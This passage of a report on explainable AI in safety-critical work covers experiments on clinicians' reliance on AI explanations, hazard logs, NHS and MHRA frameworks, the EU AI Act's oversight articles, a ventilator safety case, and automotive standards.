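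He and colleagues then replaced the explanations for ten cases with scrambled ones without telling the clinicians. The benefit shrank and in some cases reversed, most of all for juniors. This shows that the clinicians took in what the explanations contained, but it doesn't show how much worse their doses became, because the benefit score combines accuracy with confidence. The unscrambled explanations may also be misleading, because the researchers had built medical knowledge into the procedure that calculates the explanation, not into the model that recommends the dose. This could have made an explanation more plausible in a case where the model's recommendation was based on the wrong reasons.

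### Expertise, time and workload

*The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance* (2026) summarises earlier research as showing that experts tend to under-rely on AI and novices to over-rely on it. If so, making an explanation more persuasive might lead a consultant to accept good advice she would have dismissed, but the same explanation might make a trainee even less critical.

Experts can over-rely too. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review, describes a study in which Dratsch and colleagues gave 27 radiologists suggested categories for 50 mammograms. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong. The radiologists had no explanations, so the figures show the problem that an explanation would have to solve:

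| Experience | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience more than doubled the chance of resisting a wrong suggestion, but even the most experienced radiologists were wrong more often than not.

Whether explanations help less experienced people more is less certain. Gaube and colleagues found a significant benefit for physicians outside radiology (5.7%) and a smaller, non-significant one for radiologists (3.4%), but they did not test whether the two benefits differed, and the difference between them could easily be chance. A study by He and colleagues reports a clear improvement only among junior clinicians, but each group had four people. Both experiments do suggest that people who have the most to gain from good explanations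 also depend most on their quality, since the juniors also suffered most from the scrambled ones.

Junior doctors can also guard against unsafe recommendations by asking for help. In the simulated ward, juniors requested a second opinion 70% of the time and seniors 28%. Counting these requests, Festor and colleagues found that juniors stopped or escalated 94% of the unsafe recommendations and seniors 91%. A hospital with no senior doctor available at night can't assume the same result.

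These experiments provide much less evidence about time pressure. Festor and colleagues did not put their physicians under any, and Spitzer and colleagues set no time limit. In the 2023 prescribing study, doctors took an average of 83 seconds per patient with the explanation and 79 without it, so they can't have spent long reading it. Workload also depends on the explanation's format. Chu and colleagues found that decision trees required the least mental effort, while flowcharts took the longest to use. The clinicians whom Tonekaboni and colleagues interviewed saw little use for examples of similar patients when time was short. The physicians in the eye-tracking study seem to have agreed, since they rated training examples only 1.4 out of 4.

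In *Reimagining explainability in expert contexts*, Simkute (2024) proposes designing explanations to suit the user's expertise, the risk and the time available. She developed this framework from human factors research and workshops with interface designers. The framework is a sensible starting point, but researchers still need to test whether explanations designed this way improve decisions.

Time pressure also limits how far the medical results apply elsewhere. An air traffic controller or a driver may have seconds to act, and a plant operator may face dozens of alarms at once. If doctors with no time limit barely look at explanations, it seems optimistic to expect people in those jobs to look at them more, but experiments in control rooms and vehicles would be needed to test this.

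### From the vignette to the ward

Most of these experiments used vignettes, short written cases with fixed information. All participants see the same patients, so researchers can attribute a difference in decisions to the explanation. But as Nagendran and colleagues point out, a doctor reading a vignette can't watch a patient over time or see how a treatment works. She also knows that a wrong decision won't hurt anyone.

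Errors are probably too common in these experiments as well. Dratsch and colleagues made 30% of their later suggestions wrong, and a third of the recommendations in the simulated ward were unsafe. A hospital would be unlikely to keep a system that failed so often. If a system is wrong once in 200 cases, doctors have far more time to get used to accepting its output, and by the third month they may no longer read explanations that they studied carefully on the first day. An hour-long experiment can't detect this change.

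*The Human Body is a Black Box* (Sendak, Futoma and colleagues, 2020) describes Sepsis Watch, a deep learning tool deployed at Duke University's hospital. A nurse checks a tablet for patients at high risk and phones the emergency physician, who decides whether to treat. The physician hears the risk category from the nurse and may never look at the screen, so a vignette study that shows physicians a heat map would not reflect how this tool is used.

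Sendak and colleagues gave interpretability a low priority and built trust through documentation, tests on the hospital's own patients and regular contact with staff. They argue that doctors already rely on laboratory tests without knowing exactly how the tests work, because doctors know how often the tests are wrong and regulators check them. The researchers studied a tool they had built themselves, using 27 interviews and more than 30 hours of observation. The study shows that clinicians can work with a model without explanations, but not that they made better decisions without explanations than they would have made with them.

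### Explanations for finding errors

The best argument for showing explanations to practitioners is that practitioners have information the model lacks. For example, if an explanation shows that a risk score is based on a blood pressure of 60, a nurse whose patient is sitting up and talking can tell at once that a sensor has slipped, even if she doesn't understand the model. The explanation helps because it identifies an input she can quickly check against a source other than the model. The heat maps in Jabbour and colleagues' experiment instead required a chain of inferences.

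A reasoning trace can help in a similar way even if it has low fidelity. If the trace mentions a fracture in the left hip, the radiologist can check the scan for one. She learns whether the fracture is there, but not whether the model used it to reach its answer. That may be enough for a decision about one scan, but a developer looking for the cause of repeated errors needs to know what the model used.

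Better checking can also lead to more needless rejections. Several doctors in the 2023 prescribing study said that the features in the explanation did not seem physiologically plausible. Nagendran and colleagues point out that part of AI's value is in finding patterns that clinicians don't see, and that explanations based on those patterns are unlikely to persuade them. A doctor who rejects every recommendation with an unfamiliar reason will catch some errors but also miss some of the system's best advice.

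To test whether explanations help users find errors, an evaluator should include realistic wrong outputs, each with the explanation that the method produces for it. A second group should see the same outputs without explanations, for comparison. The evaluator should report separately how often people accept right outputs and how often they accept wrong ones, then weigh the consequences of rejecting right outputs against those of accepting wrong ones. If the explanations make people accept more wrong outputs, the safety team should record this as a hazard, even if users like the explanations.

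## Explanations in safety risk management

A radiologist who looks at a heat map wants to know whether it fits what she sees in the scan. A safety engineer wants to know which hazard the heat map helps people find or control, how far it reduces the risk, and what new hazard it introduces. They can reach opposite verdicts on the same explanation. If an explanation shows that a model treats asthma as lowering a pneumonia patient's risk, a physician would reject the model's reasoning, but an engineer would value the explanation because it shows that the hospital might send asthma patients home. A heat map that every radiologist finds sensible may also be irrelevant to every hazard the engineer has identified.

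### From hazard to remaining risk

*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026), a paper on safety cases for advanced AI, describes risk management as a process that continues throughout a system's life. Engineers identify hazards, set an acceptable level of risk, control the risks and record their reasoning. The international risk management standard for medical devices is ISO 14971. According to *MQG4AI Towards Responsible High-risk AI* (2025), the standard also covers the risk that remains after the manufacturer has applied its controls, and any new risks the controls introduce. A manufacturer that adds an explanation to control one risk therefore has to look for any risks the explanation creates.

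Explanations are most useful for identifying hazards and tracing their causes. Suppose a feature attribution shows that a sepsis model gives almost no weight to blood lactate, which often rises in sepsis. A possible hazard is that the model will miss patients whose main sign of sepsis is high lactate. The engineers may find the cause in the training data. For example, the hospital may have rarely ordered lactate tests.

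The attribution is much less help in rating the risk, because it doesn't show how many patients the model will miss or how ill they will become. The engineers need to estimate these by counting the model's errors on past patients and asking clinicians about the consequences. They can then control the risk by retraining the model, or by adding a rule that sends every patient with high lactate to a doctor. An explanation is itself a control only when the hospital shows it to staff and relies on them to catch the model's errors.

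### Explanations as a control

Engineers prefer controls built into a system over controls that depend on somebody's attention. A dose limit on an infusion pump works no matter who is on shift. An explanation prevents harm only if it reveals the error and someone reads it in time, recognises what is wrong and can act.

The chances of success at each step multiply. In an invented example, clinicians read the explanation for 60% of the model's wrong outputs, recognise the error in half of those cases, and have the time and authority to change the decision in 90% of the cases they recognise. The explanation then stops 0.6 × 0.5 × 0.9 = 27% of the errors. A better explanation might raise the second figure but would not help a clinician who never opens it. The eye-tracking study and the experiment with biased models, described in the previous section, suggest that the first two figures may often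 be low.

Some explanations come too late to prevent harm. *Safety Implications of Explainable Artificial Intelligence in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2024) gives the example of a car that drives through a red light. A passenger asks why, and the system correctly answers that the car made a mistake and should have stopped. This answer could help engineers find a fault in the car's perception, but it can't protect anyone at that junction.

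For comparison, the *AI Airlock Sandbox Pilot Programme Report* (2025) describes a control that doesn't rely on users to notice errors. The report is from the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA), the UK's medical device regulator. One product in the MHRA's pilot, SmartGuideline, uses a language model to answer doctors' questions. Its developers made the model retrieve passages from national clinical guidelines and base its answers on them. Over 436 questions, a baseline model produced 23 hallucinations (made-up or unsupported statements), while SmartGuideline produced none.

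Built-in controls have their own problems. Even with zero errors in 436 questions, the true error rate could be as high as about 0.7%, and the MHRA notes that reducing hallucinations may increase omissions. Engineers can also only build controls for failures they foresee, which is the best argument for keeping explanations as an additional control. A nurse can catch a fault like the slipped blood pressure sensor in the previous section even if nobody planned for it. But if nurses keep catching the same fault, engineers should build an automatic check for it.

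### Explanations as a source of hazard

System-theoretic process analysis (STPA) is a method for finding hazards in how people and machines control a system. Analysts take each action that affects safety and ask what would happen if it were missing, unsafe, too early or too late, or if it stopped too soon or went on too long. *From Silos to Systems* (2024) found that this step needs little change for AI systems, although the answers often depend on working conditions as well as technical timing.

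Engineers can ask similar questions about an explanation. The examples in this table are invented:

| Failure | In a sepsis warning system | Possible result |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong | The list of reasons leaves out the falling blood pressure behind the alert | A nurse dismisses a correct alert |
| Late | The reasons appear a minute after the alert | A doctor waits for them before ordering treatment |
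| Missing | The display gives no reasons when a blood test is outstanding | Staff assume that the alert is a fault |
| Inconsistent | The reasons keep changing while the patient's condition stays the same | Staff stop reading them |
| Overloading | The display lists 30 features | A nurse overlooks the one that matters |

The effect of a wrong explanation depends on what the model has done. If a wrong explanation accompanies a wrong alert, a nurse might dismiss the alert for a bad reason and do no harm. A wrong explanation is dangerous when it makes a correct output look wrong or a wrong output look right. In the red-light example, the system might tell the passenger that the light had turned green, which would give the passenger no reason to take over before the next junction. *Safety Implications of Explainable Artificial Intelligence in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* calls an unsafe action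 with an incorrect explanation the most undesirable combination, because the explanation can't help anyone correct the fault.

The cause of a misleading explanation may lie well outside the software that computes it. *From Silos to Systems* includes cases where a data team selects the wrong clinical variables, and where developers receive incomplete safety requirements or run out of time before a deadline. An engineer who corrects a misleading display without asking how it got through testing may leave the cause in place.

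An explanation can increase over-reliance on the AI system even when it is accurate, timely and clear. The engineer should record over-reliance as a separate hazard, because making the explanation more accurate may not reduce it.

### A hazard-log entry for a misleading explanation

A hazard log records each hazard with its causes, controls and remaining risk. The entry worked out here is invented, including all its numbers. A hospital's sepsis system shows each alert with the three features that have the highest SHAP scores. For one patient, the features raised the predicted risk by these amounts:

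| Feature | Percentage points | On the display? |
|---|---|---|
| Heart rate | 6 | Yes |
| Recent surgery | 5 | Yes |
| Age | 4 | Yes |
| Breathing rate | 3.5 | No |
| Lactate | 3.5 | No |
| Blood pressure | 3.5 | No |

A nurse sees an elderly patient with a fast heart rate after an operation, attributes it to pain, and closes the alert. She can't see three features that together raised the risk by 10.5 points, far more than heart rate did, and would have pointed her towards sepsis. SHAP divided the credit among them, so none ranked in the top three. Although every score is correct, the explanation misleads her because the display shows only the top three features.

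The safety team estimates how many extra treatment delays this will cause in a year:

$$\text{extra delays}=N\times m\times(d_1-d_0)\times(1-c)$$

The system gives *N* = 200 correct alerts a year, and *m* = 10% of them come with a misleading list. Staff dismiss *d*<sub>1</sub> = 25% of those alerts, and would dismiss *d*<sub>0</sub> = 5% if the display gave no reasons. Routine checks catch *c* = 50% of the wrongly dismissed alerts in time. The misleading lists therefore lead to 200 × 0.1 × (0.25 − 0.05) × (1 − 0.5) = 2 extra delays a year.

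The hospital rates severity and likelihood from 1 to 5 and multiplies them. Untreated sepsis can kill, so the severity is 5. A likelihood of 4 means at least once a year, 3 at least once in five years, and 2 at least once in twenty years. The initial likelihood is 4, so the initial risk is 5 × 4 = 20. The hospital's plan allows no more than 12.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Hazard | A patient with sepsis goes untreated because staff dismiss a correct alert |
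| Cause | The display shows three features, and SHAP divides the credit among related signs |
| Initial risk | Severity 5 × likelihood 4 = 20 |
| Control 1 | The display groups related signs and shows their combined score |
| Control 2 | Staff can't close an alert until they enter a new set of observations |
| Control 3 | Training explains that the list is incomplete |
| Remaining risk | Severity 5 × likelihood 2 = 10 |
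| New hazards | A group score can hide a faulty sensor, and extra observations take nurses away from other patients |
| Monitoring | Review every dismissed alert for a patient who turns out to have sepsis |

Grouping the signs reduces the share of misleading lists from 10% to 1%. Requiring new observations raises the share of mistakes that staff catch in time from 50% to 80%. The estimate falls to 200 × 0.01 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.08 delays a year, or about one every twelve years. The team does not count training as reducing the risk, because it has no evidence that training changes what nurses do on night shifts. The severity stays at 5 because a delay is as dangerous as before.

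The number with the weakest support is *d*<sub>1</sub>. To measure it, the hospital would have to compare staff who see misleading lists with staff who see the same alerts without reasons. If staff dismissed 65% of alerts with misleading lists instead of 25%, the estimate after all the controls would be 0.24 delays a year, or about one every four years. The likelihood would return to 3 and the risk to 15, above the hospital's limit. An entry with a precise score but a guessed *d*<sub>1</sub> could therefore lead the hospital to accept a risk that its plan rules out.

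The controls also have drawbacks. If the system also produces 800 false alerts a year and a set of observations takes six minutes, the second control uses 100 hours of nursing time. Removing the explanation would avoid the problem, but nurses would lose a way to spot faulty readings. According to *MQG4AI Towards Responsible High-risk AI*, the EU's medical device rules require manufacturers to reduce risks as far as possible without worsening the balance of benefit and risk. A manufacturer can judge that balance only if it has measured the explanation's benefits.

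### The Explainability-Enabled Clinical Safety Framework

Two standards govern the safety of health software in England's National Health Service (NHS). DCB0129 applies to manufacturers, and DCB0160 to the organisations that deploy and use the software. They require a hazard log, a clinical safety case showing that the remaining risks are acceptable, and monitoring after deployment. Gigiu (2025), in *Embedding Explainable AI in NHS Clinical Safety*, points out that the standards were written when software reliably gave the same output for the same input. They don't define what evidence a manufacturer should give about an AI model's reasoning or changes in it.

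Gigiu, a nurse and independent researcher, proposes the Explainability-Enabled Clinical Safety Framework (ECSF) to fill this gap. It adds no new documents. It sets five checkpoints at which explanations supply evidence for documents that the safety team already keeps:

| Checkpoint | Evidence from explanations | Document |
|---|---|---|
| Hazard identification | Rankings of features across the whole model, checks for bias | Hazard Log |
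| Validation and verification | Explanations of single cases, compared with clinical expectations | Clinical Risk Management File |
| Clinical evaluation | Clinicians' review of the explanations that they will see | Clinical Evaluation Report |
| Risk control and safety justification | A summary of the findings, linked to the remaining risks and the safety argument | Clinical Safety Case |
| Post-market surveillance | Changes in explanations over time | Surveillance plan and reports |

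Elsewhere in the paper, Gigiu puts the evidence from the second checkpoint in the Clinical Safety Case, so a hospital adopting the framework would have to decide where that evidence belongs.

A simulated sepsis warning system illustrates the process. SHAP scores combined over many patients show that the model relies heavily on age and white blood cell count and too little on lactate and breathing rate. The safety team concludes that the model might miss patients with unusual symptoms. It records this in the hazard log, with an analysis of how the failure could happen and how it could affect patients. The developers add data and retrain the model. New SHAP results show a better balance of features, and LIME explanations of individual predictions match what clinicians expect. After deployment, the team regularly checks whether the explanations have changed.

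The first step uses the explanation well because it gives the team a specific failure to look for. The evidence that retraining controlled the hazard is much weaker. The hazard was that the model would miss patients, so the team needs to know how many patients with unusual symptoms it missed before and after retraining. A more even ranking of features doesn't show this. The LIME comparison tests plausibility, and none of the five checkpoints explicitly requires a test of fidelity. For language models, Gigiu suggests using summaries of the model's chain of thought as evidence, although such text can leave out what determined the answer.

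Gigiu acknowledges several of these limits. He describes explanations as corroborating evidence to use alongside tests of performance, bias and safety, and recommends reporting how stable the explanations are and keeping each version. He also suggests starting with lower-risk products, such as clinical documentation tools. Nobody has tested the framework in a working NHS hospital. The paper gives no figures for the sepsis example and lists a prototype model as future work, so the SHAP and LIME results seem to be illustrations. They show which document each finding would go into, but not whether the framework would prevent harm.

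### The AI Airlock

The MHRA set up the AI Airlock to work through regulatory problems with the makers of real AI products. The MHRA's *Insights from the AI Airlock Simulation Workshops* describes an online workshop on explanations, held on 18 March 2025 as part of the pilot. The workshop, which the agency calls a simulation, was a structured discussion in which experts from the NHS, government, universities and industry heard introductory presentations and then considered a product called OncoFlow in small groups. It did not compare clinical decisions made with and without explanations.

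OncoFlow extracts information from cancer patients' records and matches it to treatment guidelines to help a team of specialists prepare for its meeting. The groups discussed three ways to explain OncoFlow: a written statement of how the product works, a display of the model's reasoning steps, and feature attributions such as SHAP and LIME.

Many of the participants' concerns would fit in a hazard log. Explanations could overload clinicians with too much detail, or lead to blind trust if they gave too little. Clinicians might doubt their own judgement when they override the system, and a little knowledge of AI could make them overconfident. Earlier MHRA work had found that an explanation method can increase the risk of human error by adding another layer for people to interpret. Participants noted that SHAP and LIME themselves need explaining.

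They favoured displays with a short summary and further detail on request, and wanted the system to show what information it lacked. OncoFlow, for example, has a patient's record but may have no information about her home circumstances or preferences. They also proposed comparing several explanation methods, since agreement might indicate reliability. However, two methods that fill in missing features in the same unrealistic way can agree and both be wrong.

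The workshop report is not formal MHRA policy. In its account of the whole pilot, the MHRA says that the workshops had no structured method of analysis and that readers should treat their findings as exploratory. The findings are a reasonable source of hazards to investigate, but they do not show how often those hazards occur.

The pilot also tested OncoFlow's software on 9,000 pathology and 3,000 radiology reports from breast cancer patients. A readable system of hand-written rules performed poorly at extracting the clinical details, while the best configuration of a language model reached 90% accuracy. This result seems to conflict with the workshop report, which calls it a myth that interpretability must reduce accuracy. However, the rules were a weak baseline, and a stronger readable system might have narrowed the gap.

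OncoFlow's team used SHAP and LIME to show which clinical details influenced the output, and clinicians reviewed whether the results were meaningful and trustworthy. In a survey of 16 clinicians, 12 said understanding the AI's reasoning was extremely important, and only one was comfortable accepting a recommendation without any reasoning. Seven wanted a full breakdown of the data and logic, six preferred step-by-step reasoning, and three were satisfied with a brief summary. The MHRA does not report measuring whether explanations improved the clinicians' decisions, so the survey can guide the design of a display but is not evidence that the display controls a risk.

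Another project in the pilot shows how inexperience and irregular hours might weaken any control that relies on people. A monitoring dashboard called FAMOS tracked how often staff at two NHS sites agreed with AI readings of chest X-rays. Agreement rose over time in Glasgow and stayed fairly stable in Leeds. The four Glasgow readers were trainees who worked irregular hours, including nights. Leeds had three radiographers with more than ten years' experience and one trainee, all working during the day.

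The report's summary calls the Glasgow pattern over-reliance, but the case study says only that it may suggest automation bias. That caution is justified, since the analysis was unfinished, the two groups differed in both experience and hours, and people may agree with a system more often because they have learned when it is right. To distinguish such learning from over-reliance, the dashboard would have to separate agreement with correct readings from agreement with wrong ones.

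The MHRA also found little in existing rules to guide an engineer who wants to use explanations as a risk control. The UK's medical device regulations don't mention explainability, and the main usability standard doesn't fully address explanations that encourage over-reliance. But according to the MHRA, under BS/AAMI 34971, the guidance on applying ISO 14971 to machine learning, manufacturers who can't fully explain their systems should justify this and reduce the resulting risks in other ways. The MHRA's *AI Airlock Phase 2 Programme Report* describes a second phase of the Airlock, which ran from April 2025 to March 2026 with seven candidates.

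### What the EU AI Act requires

Article 9 of the EU's AI Act of 2024 requires providers of high-risk AI systems to manage risk throughout the system's lifecycle, including risks from reasonably foreseeable misuse. They must first eliminate or reduce risks through design as far as technically feasible, then control those they can't eliminate, and give the organisations that deploy the system the information they need. This order matches engineers' preference for built-in controls. A provider that could remove a hazard by changing the model would find it hard to justify explaining the hazard to users instead.

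Article 13 requires that deployers be able to interpret the system's output and use it appropriately. The system must come with concise, complete, correct and clear instructions that cover its capabilities and limitations. *Bridging the Transparency Gap* (2023), which analyses a draft of the Act, treats these instructions as a form of explanation that users receive before they run the system. The Act doesn't prescribe an explanation method or a minimum level of fidelity.

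Article 14 requires systems to be designed so that people can oversee them effectively. As *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* (2026) summarises it, overseers must know what the system can and can't do, guard against their own automation bias, interpret the system's output correctly, and be able to reject an output or shut the system down. *Bridging the Transparency Gap* identifies the clause on interpreting outputs as the one that covers explanations, which the clause calls "interpretation tools and methods".

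*Constitutive vs. Corrective* (2026) interprets Article 14 as requiring someone who is prepared and in a position to monitor the system and intervene, so putting a person in front of a screen is not enough. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (2024) sets out four conditions for effective oversight: the overseer needs the power to change the outcome, access to the relevant knowledge, enough self-control to act on their judgement, and intentions that fit the role. An explanation helps mainly with knowledge. It can't give a junior nurse the authority to override an alert or make a tired doctor more attentive.

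The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed these requirements because technical standards and national arrangements for checking compliance were late. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, which include emergency patient triage and safety components in electricity and water supply. They will apply from 2 August 2028 to AI in products covered by the EU product laws in Annex I, such as medical devices. The Commission may limit particular requirements where a product law already gives equivalent protection.

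The three articles don't apply directly to cars, trains and aircraft, but the EU must take the requirements into account when it writes the rules for those sectors. The EU has now moved machinery to this group, and the Commission must add corresponding requirements to the machinery rules by 2 August 2028.

Systems already on the market on the relevant date are exempt until their designs change significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. In 2031, a private hospital could therefore still be using a sepsis model that has never had to meet Article 14.

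## Explanations as evidence in a safety case

Before anyone uses a system, an assessor has to decide from its safety case whether the controls in its hazard log are enough. An explanation can be evidence in the safety case, alongside test results, but it supports a safety claim only if several assumptions hold. Specialists disagree about whether those assumptions can be justified well enough.

### From a heat map to a safety claim

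Suppose a hospital wants to use a pneumonia detector, and its safety team worries that the model reads the label in the corner of the X-ray. An invented part of the safety case might look like this:

| Part of the argument | Content |
|---|---|
| Main claim | The detector is safe enough to sort this hospital's X-rays |
| Sub-claim | Its output depends on the lungs, not on labels or other marks |
| Evidence | In 990 of 1,000 heat maps, nearly all of the highlighted area is inside the lungs |
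| Assumption 1 | The heat maps show what the model used |
| Assumption 2 | The 1,000 X-rays resemble those the hospital will take |
| Assumption 3 | Any shortcut would appear as a highlighted area outside the lungs |

An assessor can accept the figure of 990 and still reject the sub-claim. The third assumption is false if the model has learned a scanner's faint texture, which covers the lungs too. The team could instead blank out the labels and count how many outputs change. That test supports only a narrower sub-claim about the labels, but it doesn't depend on a faithful heat map.

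In Goal Structuring Notation, a common way to draw the tree of claims and evidence, a diamond marks a claim that still needs support, so an assessor can see which parts of the argument are unfinished.

### A model for taking patients off a ventilator

Jia and colleagues worked through a real example in intensive care. A patient who can't breathe unaided has a tube in the windpipe, connected to a ventilator. If doctors remove the tube (extubation) too early, they may have to put it back urgently. If they wait too long, the patient risks discomfort and complications such as pneumonia. The safety requirement was that the "prediction of readiness for extubation is timely".

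They used MIMIC-III, a public database of intensive care records, to train models that predict from 25 features whether a patient will be ready within the next hour. They compared six types of model by the area under the ROC curve, which is the probability that a model scores a randomly chosen positive case higher than a randomly chosen negative one. A value of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

| Model | Area under the curve |
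|---|---|
| Convolutional neural network | 0.923 |
| Logistic regression | 0.827 |
| Support vector machine | 0.826 |
| Decision tree | 0.808 |
| Ordinary neural network | 0.784 |
| Random forest | 0.748 |

They chose the convolutional network, which nobody can read directly, and used three explanation methods to make up for its opacity.

#### Influential patients

The first method helped the team decide which patients to train on. Some patients needed the tube again within 48 hours, perhaps because doctors had removed it too early. If so, a model trained on their records would learn to make the same mistake. The team trained one network without these patients and another with them, and found only a slight difference in accuracy. They then picked a test patient for whom the two networks disagreed. The first network correctly predicted that she still needed the ventilator, while the second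 predicted that she was ready to come off it.

To find out which training patients had pushed the second network towards its error, they calculated an influence score for each one:

$$s(z)=\nabla L(z_{\text{test}})^{\top}\,H^{-1}\,\nabla L(z)$$

*L* is the model's error on a patient, ∇*L* is how that error responds to small changes in the model's parameters, and *H* is the curvature of the total training error. A positive score means that giving training patient *z* slightly more weight would reduce the error on the test patient.

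As an invented example, a model predicts the same number of days on a ventilator for everyone, the average of 10. If *L* is half the squared error, *H* is 1 and the score is (10 − *z*<sub>test</sub>)(10 − *z*). For a test patient who needed 14 days, a training patient who needed 16 scores (−4)(−6) = 24. The score is positive because giving that training patient more weight would raise the average towards 14. A training patient who needed 7 days scores (−4)(3) = −12, because giving that patient more weight would make the prediction worse.

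Three of the 15 training patients whose data most harmed the real network had needed the tube again. Among the most influential patients in this group, more had data that harmed the network than helped it, so Jia and colleagues left the whole group out of the training data.

This analysis is a good way to find a possible cause, but it is weak support for the decision. Whether three out of 15 is a lot depends on how common such patients are in the data. The two networks were about equally accurate, so the second was probably right about other test patients, and the same analysis of one of them might have favoured keeping the group. It would be more convincing to compare, over all the test patients, how often each network recommends removing the tube too early.

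#### Feature importance

Jia and colleagues intended the second method to show that the network relies on valid clinical factors, a property they call clinical association. They used DeepLIFT, a feature attribution method that compares a network's response to an input with its response to a reference input, and averaged each feature's scores over the whole dataset. They preferred a ranking of features to a set of extracted rules because clinicians find it easier to agree on which factors matter than on exact rules.

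The top five features were the patient's level of sedation or agitation, the share of oxygen in the air supplied, the ventilator's mode, and two airway pressures. Ethnicity, gender and age scored close to zero. Clinicians and the medical literature supported this ranking, and several of the top features appear in a published checklist for taking patients off ventilators.

This is a test of plausibility, and its value depends on whether DeepLIFT describes the network correctly. The reference input was an imaginary patient with the lowest recorded value of every feature, including heart rate, blood pressure and oxygen level. No real patient is likely to have all of these values at once, so the scores depend partly on how the network treats an unrealistic input. The team gave reasons for choosing DeepLIFT, such as its ability to handle gradients that jump or vanish, but did not test its fidelity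 to this network.

The ventilator's mode is another concern, because clinicians choose it. Some modes are unsuitable for patients who are starting to breathe for themselves, so a clinician who has already decided to take a patient off the ventilator may change the mode first. The network could then be detecting her decision instead of the patient's recovery, and she would learn little from its output. A clinician reviewing the ranking would still find the mode a sensible feature.

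#### Counterfactual distance

The third method concerned robustness, which here means that small changes to the input don't alter the prediction and that the model doesn't depend too heavily on one feature. If the nearest counterfactual is far from the real patient, the model is harder to fool. Jia and colleagues used a search method called DiCE on one 78-year-old patient. A score above 0.5 means that she should stay on the ventilator. Two of the three counterfactuals it found changed five features each:

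| Feature | Patient | Counterfactual A | Counterfactual B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breathing rate | 24 | 26 | 24 |
| Oxygen saturation | 98 | 98 | 96 |
| Airway pressure setting (PEEP) | 10 | 5 | 5 |
| Volume of each breath | 541 | 541 | 560 |
| Oxygen pressure in the blood | 124 | 108 | 124 |
| Trial of breathing unaided | No result | Passed | Passed |
| Ventilator mode | CMV/Assist/AutoFlow | PCV+ | SIMV/PSV |
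| **Model's score** | **0.93** | **0.44** | **0.36** |

The remaining counterfactual changed nine features. Jia and colleagues conclude that the prediction is robust for this patient, because at least five features have to change to reverse it. They add that one patient isn't enough and that a robustness score would require many more.

The search shows that changing five features is enough to reverse the prediction, but not that it is necessary. This is the main weakness, and a larger sample would not fix it. All three counterfactuals change the pressure setting, the breathing trial and the ventilator mode, and their other changes are mostly small, so those three changes alone might reverse the prediction. A robustness claim needs a guarantee that no smaller change would do so, but a search yields only the smallest change found. Formal verification can sometimes provide this guarantee by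 proving mathematically that no input in a given range reverses the prediction.

A long distance isn't always good, either. A network that recommended ventilation until nearly every measurement had improved would score well on this test but keep patients on the ventilator too long.

### The resulting argument

Jia and colleagues assembled the results into a partial safety argument. Its main claim is that the model meets the requirement for timely prediction, and the branches follow the stages of development:

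| Sub-claim | Evidence | State of the branch |
|---|---|---|
| The data are suitable | Outside the scope of the study | Undeveloped |
| The choice of model weighed performance against explainability | Comparison of six models | Complete |
| Training respected the safety requirement | Influential patients | Needs more, such as reasons for the training settings |
| The software is correct and repeatable | Outside the scope of the study | Undeveloped |
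| The model performs well | Comparison of six models | Complete |
| Predictions rest on valid clinical factors | Feature ranking, literature, clinicians' review | Complete |
| The model is robust | Counterfactuals for one patient | Needs more patients |

Both branches on clinical validation also contain a claim that the choice of explanation method is reasonable. Evidence of fidelity belongs under this claim, but the case study supports it only with general reasons for choosing DeepLIFT and DiCE. An assessor should probably treat the branch on clinical factors as unfinished too.

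The evidence in the performance branch shows that the convolutional network beat the other five models, but not that it is good enough. The area under the curve measures how well a model ranks cases, whereas the requirement is about time. To test the requirement, the team would have to define how many hours early or late a prediction may be and count how often the model's predictions fall outside that limit.

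Jia and colleagues say clearly that this evidence can't justify using the model on patients. They expect that clinical trials will often be necessary, and recommend other methods alongside explanations, including automated checks of the program code, measures of how much of the network the tests exercise, and formal verification. They conclude that explanation methods are valuable for assurance but not sufficient. The case study gives better support for their insufficiency than for their value. The explanations gave the team specific things to check, but in each branch a more direct test would have provided stronger evidence.

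### The automotive standards

Carmakers have more detailed standards to work from. ISO 26262 (current edition 2018) covers hazards caused by malfunctions in electrical or electronic systems, such as a failed brake controller. ISO 21448 (2022) covers hazards caused by shortcomings of the intended function, even when nothing has broken. For example, a camera and its software may work as designed and still miss a pedestrian against a low sun. Engineers applying this standard look for triggering conditions like the low sun and try to reduce the risk from both known and unknown scenarios. ISO/PAS 8800 (2024) deals specifically with AI in road vehicles.

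Explanations could play a role in testing under ISO 21448. According to *The Contribution of XAI for the Safe Development and Certification of AI* (Fresz, Göbels and colleagues, 2024), the standard recommends analysing whether a model bases its decisions on relevant data instead of artefacts, and a team can make the result a pass/fail criterion. ISO/PAS 8800 lists explainability as a safety-related property in an annex. But safety standards generally specify the required outcome and let engineers choose the method, so a carmaker still has to work out which explanation method, if any, would provide the evidence it needs.

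### Nineteen criteria for admissible evidence

*Output Type Before Quality* (Priyadershi, Pitale and colleagues, 2026) proposes a way to make that choice. It starts with admissibility, which is whether a method's type of output could in principle supply the evidence needed for a safety requirement. For example, even an accurate thermometer reading is inadmissible as evidence of a patient's weight.

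The 19 criteria are derived from the three ISO publications and AMLAS, and each is assigned to one of seven lifecycle stages: hazard identification (four criteria), safety requirements (two), data management (three), model development (one), verification (two), monitoring in operation (three) and incident investigation (four).

ISO/PAS 8800 describes how a triggering condition activates a fault or shortcoming, which produces an AI error that can spread through the system. Other clauses require the safety analysis to identify these faults, shortcomings and errors. Priyadershi and colleagues derived their first criterion from these clauses. It requires an explanation to contain a directed causal path from an input condition to hazardous behaviour. A structural causal model satisfies this criterion because it consists of arrows from causes to effects. A counterfactual explanation partially satisfies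 it because it suggests one path at a time. SHAP fails because it outputs a list of scores.

They scored six classes of method in this way on all 19 criteria:

| Method | Satisfied | Partial | Failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Structural causal model | 16 | 3 | 0 |
| Causal tracing | 9 | 7 | 3 |
| Counterfactual explanation | 5 | 7 | 7 |
| SHAP | 4 | 6 | 9 |
| Reasoning trace | 3 | 9 | 7 |
| Grad-CAM, a type of heat map | 2 | 3 | 14 |

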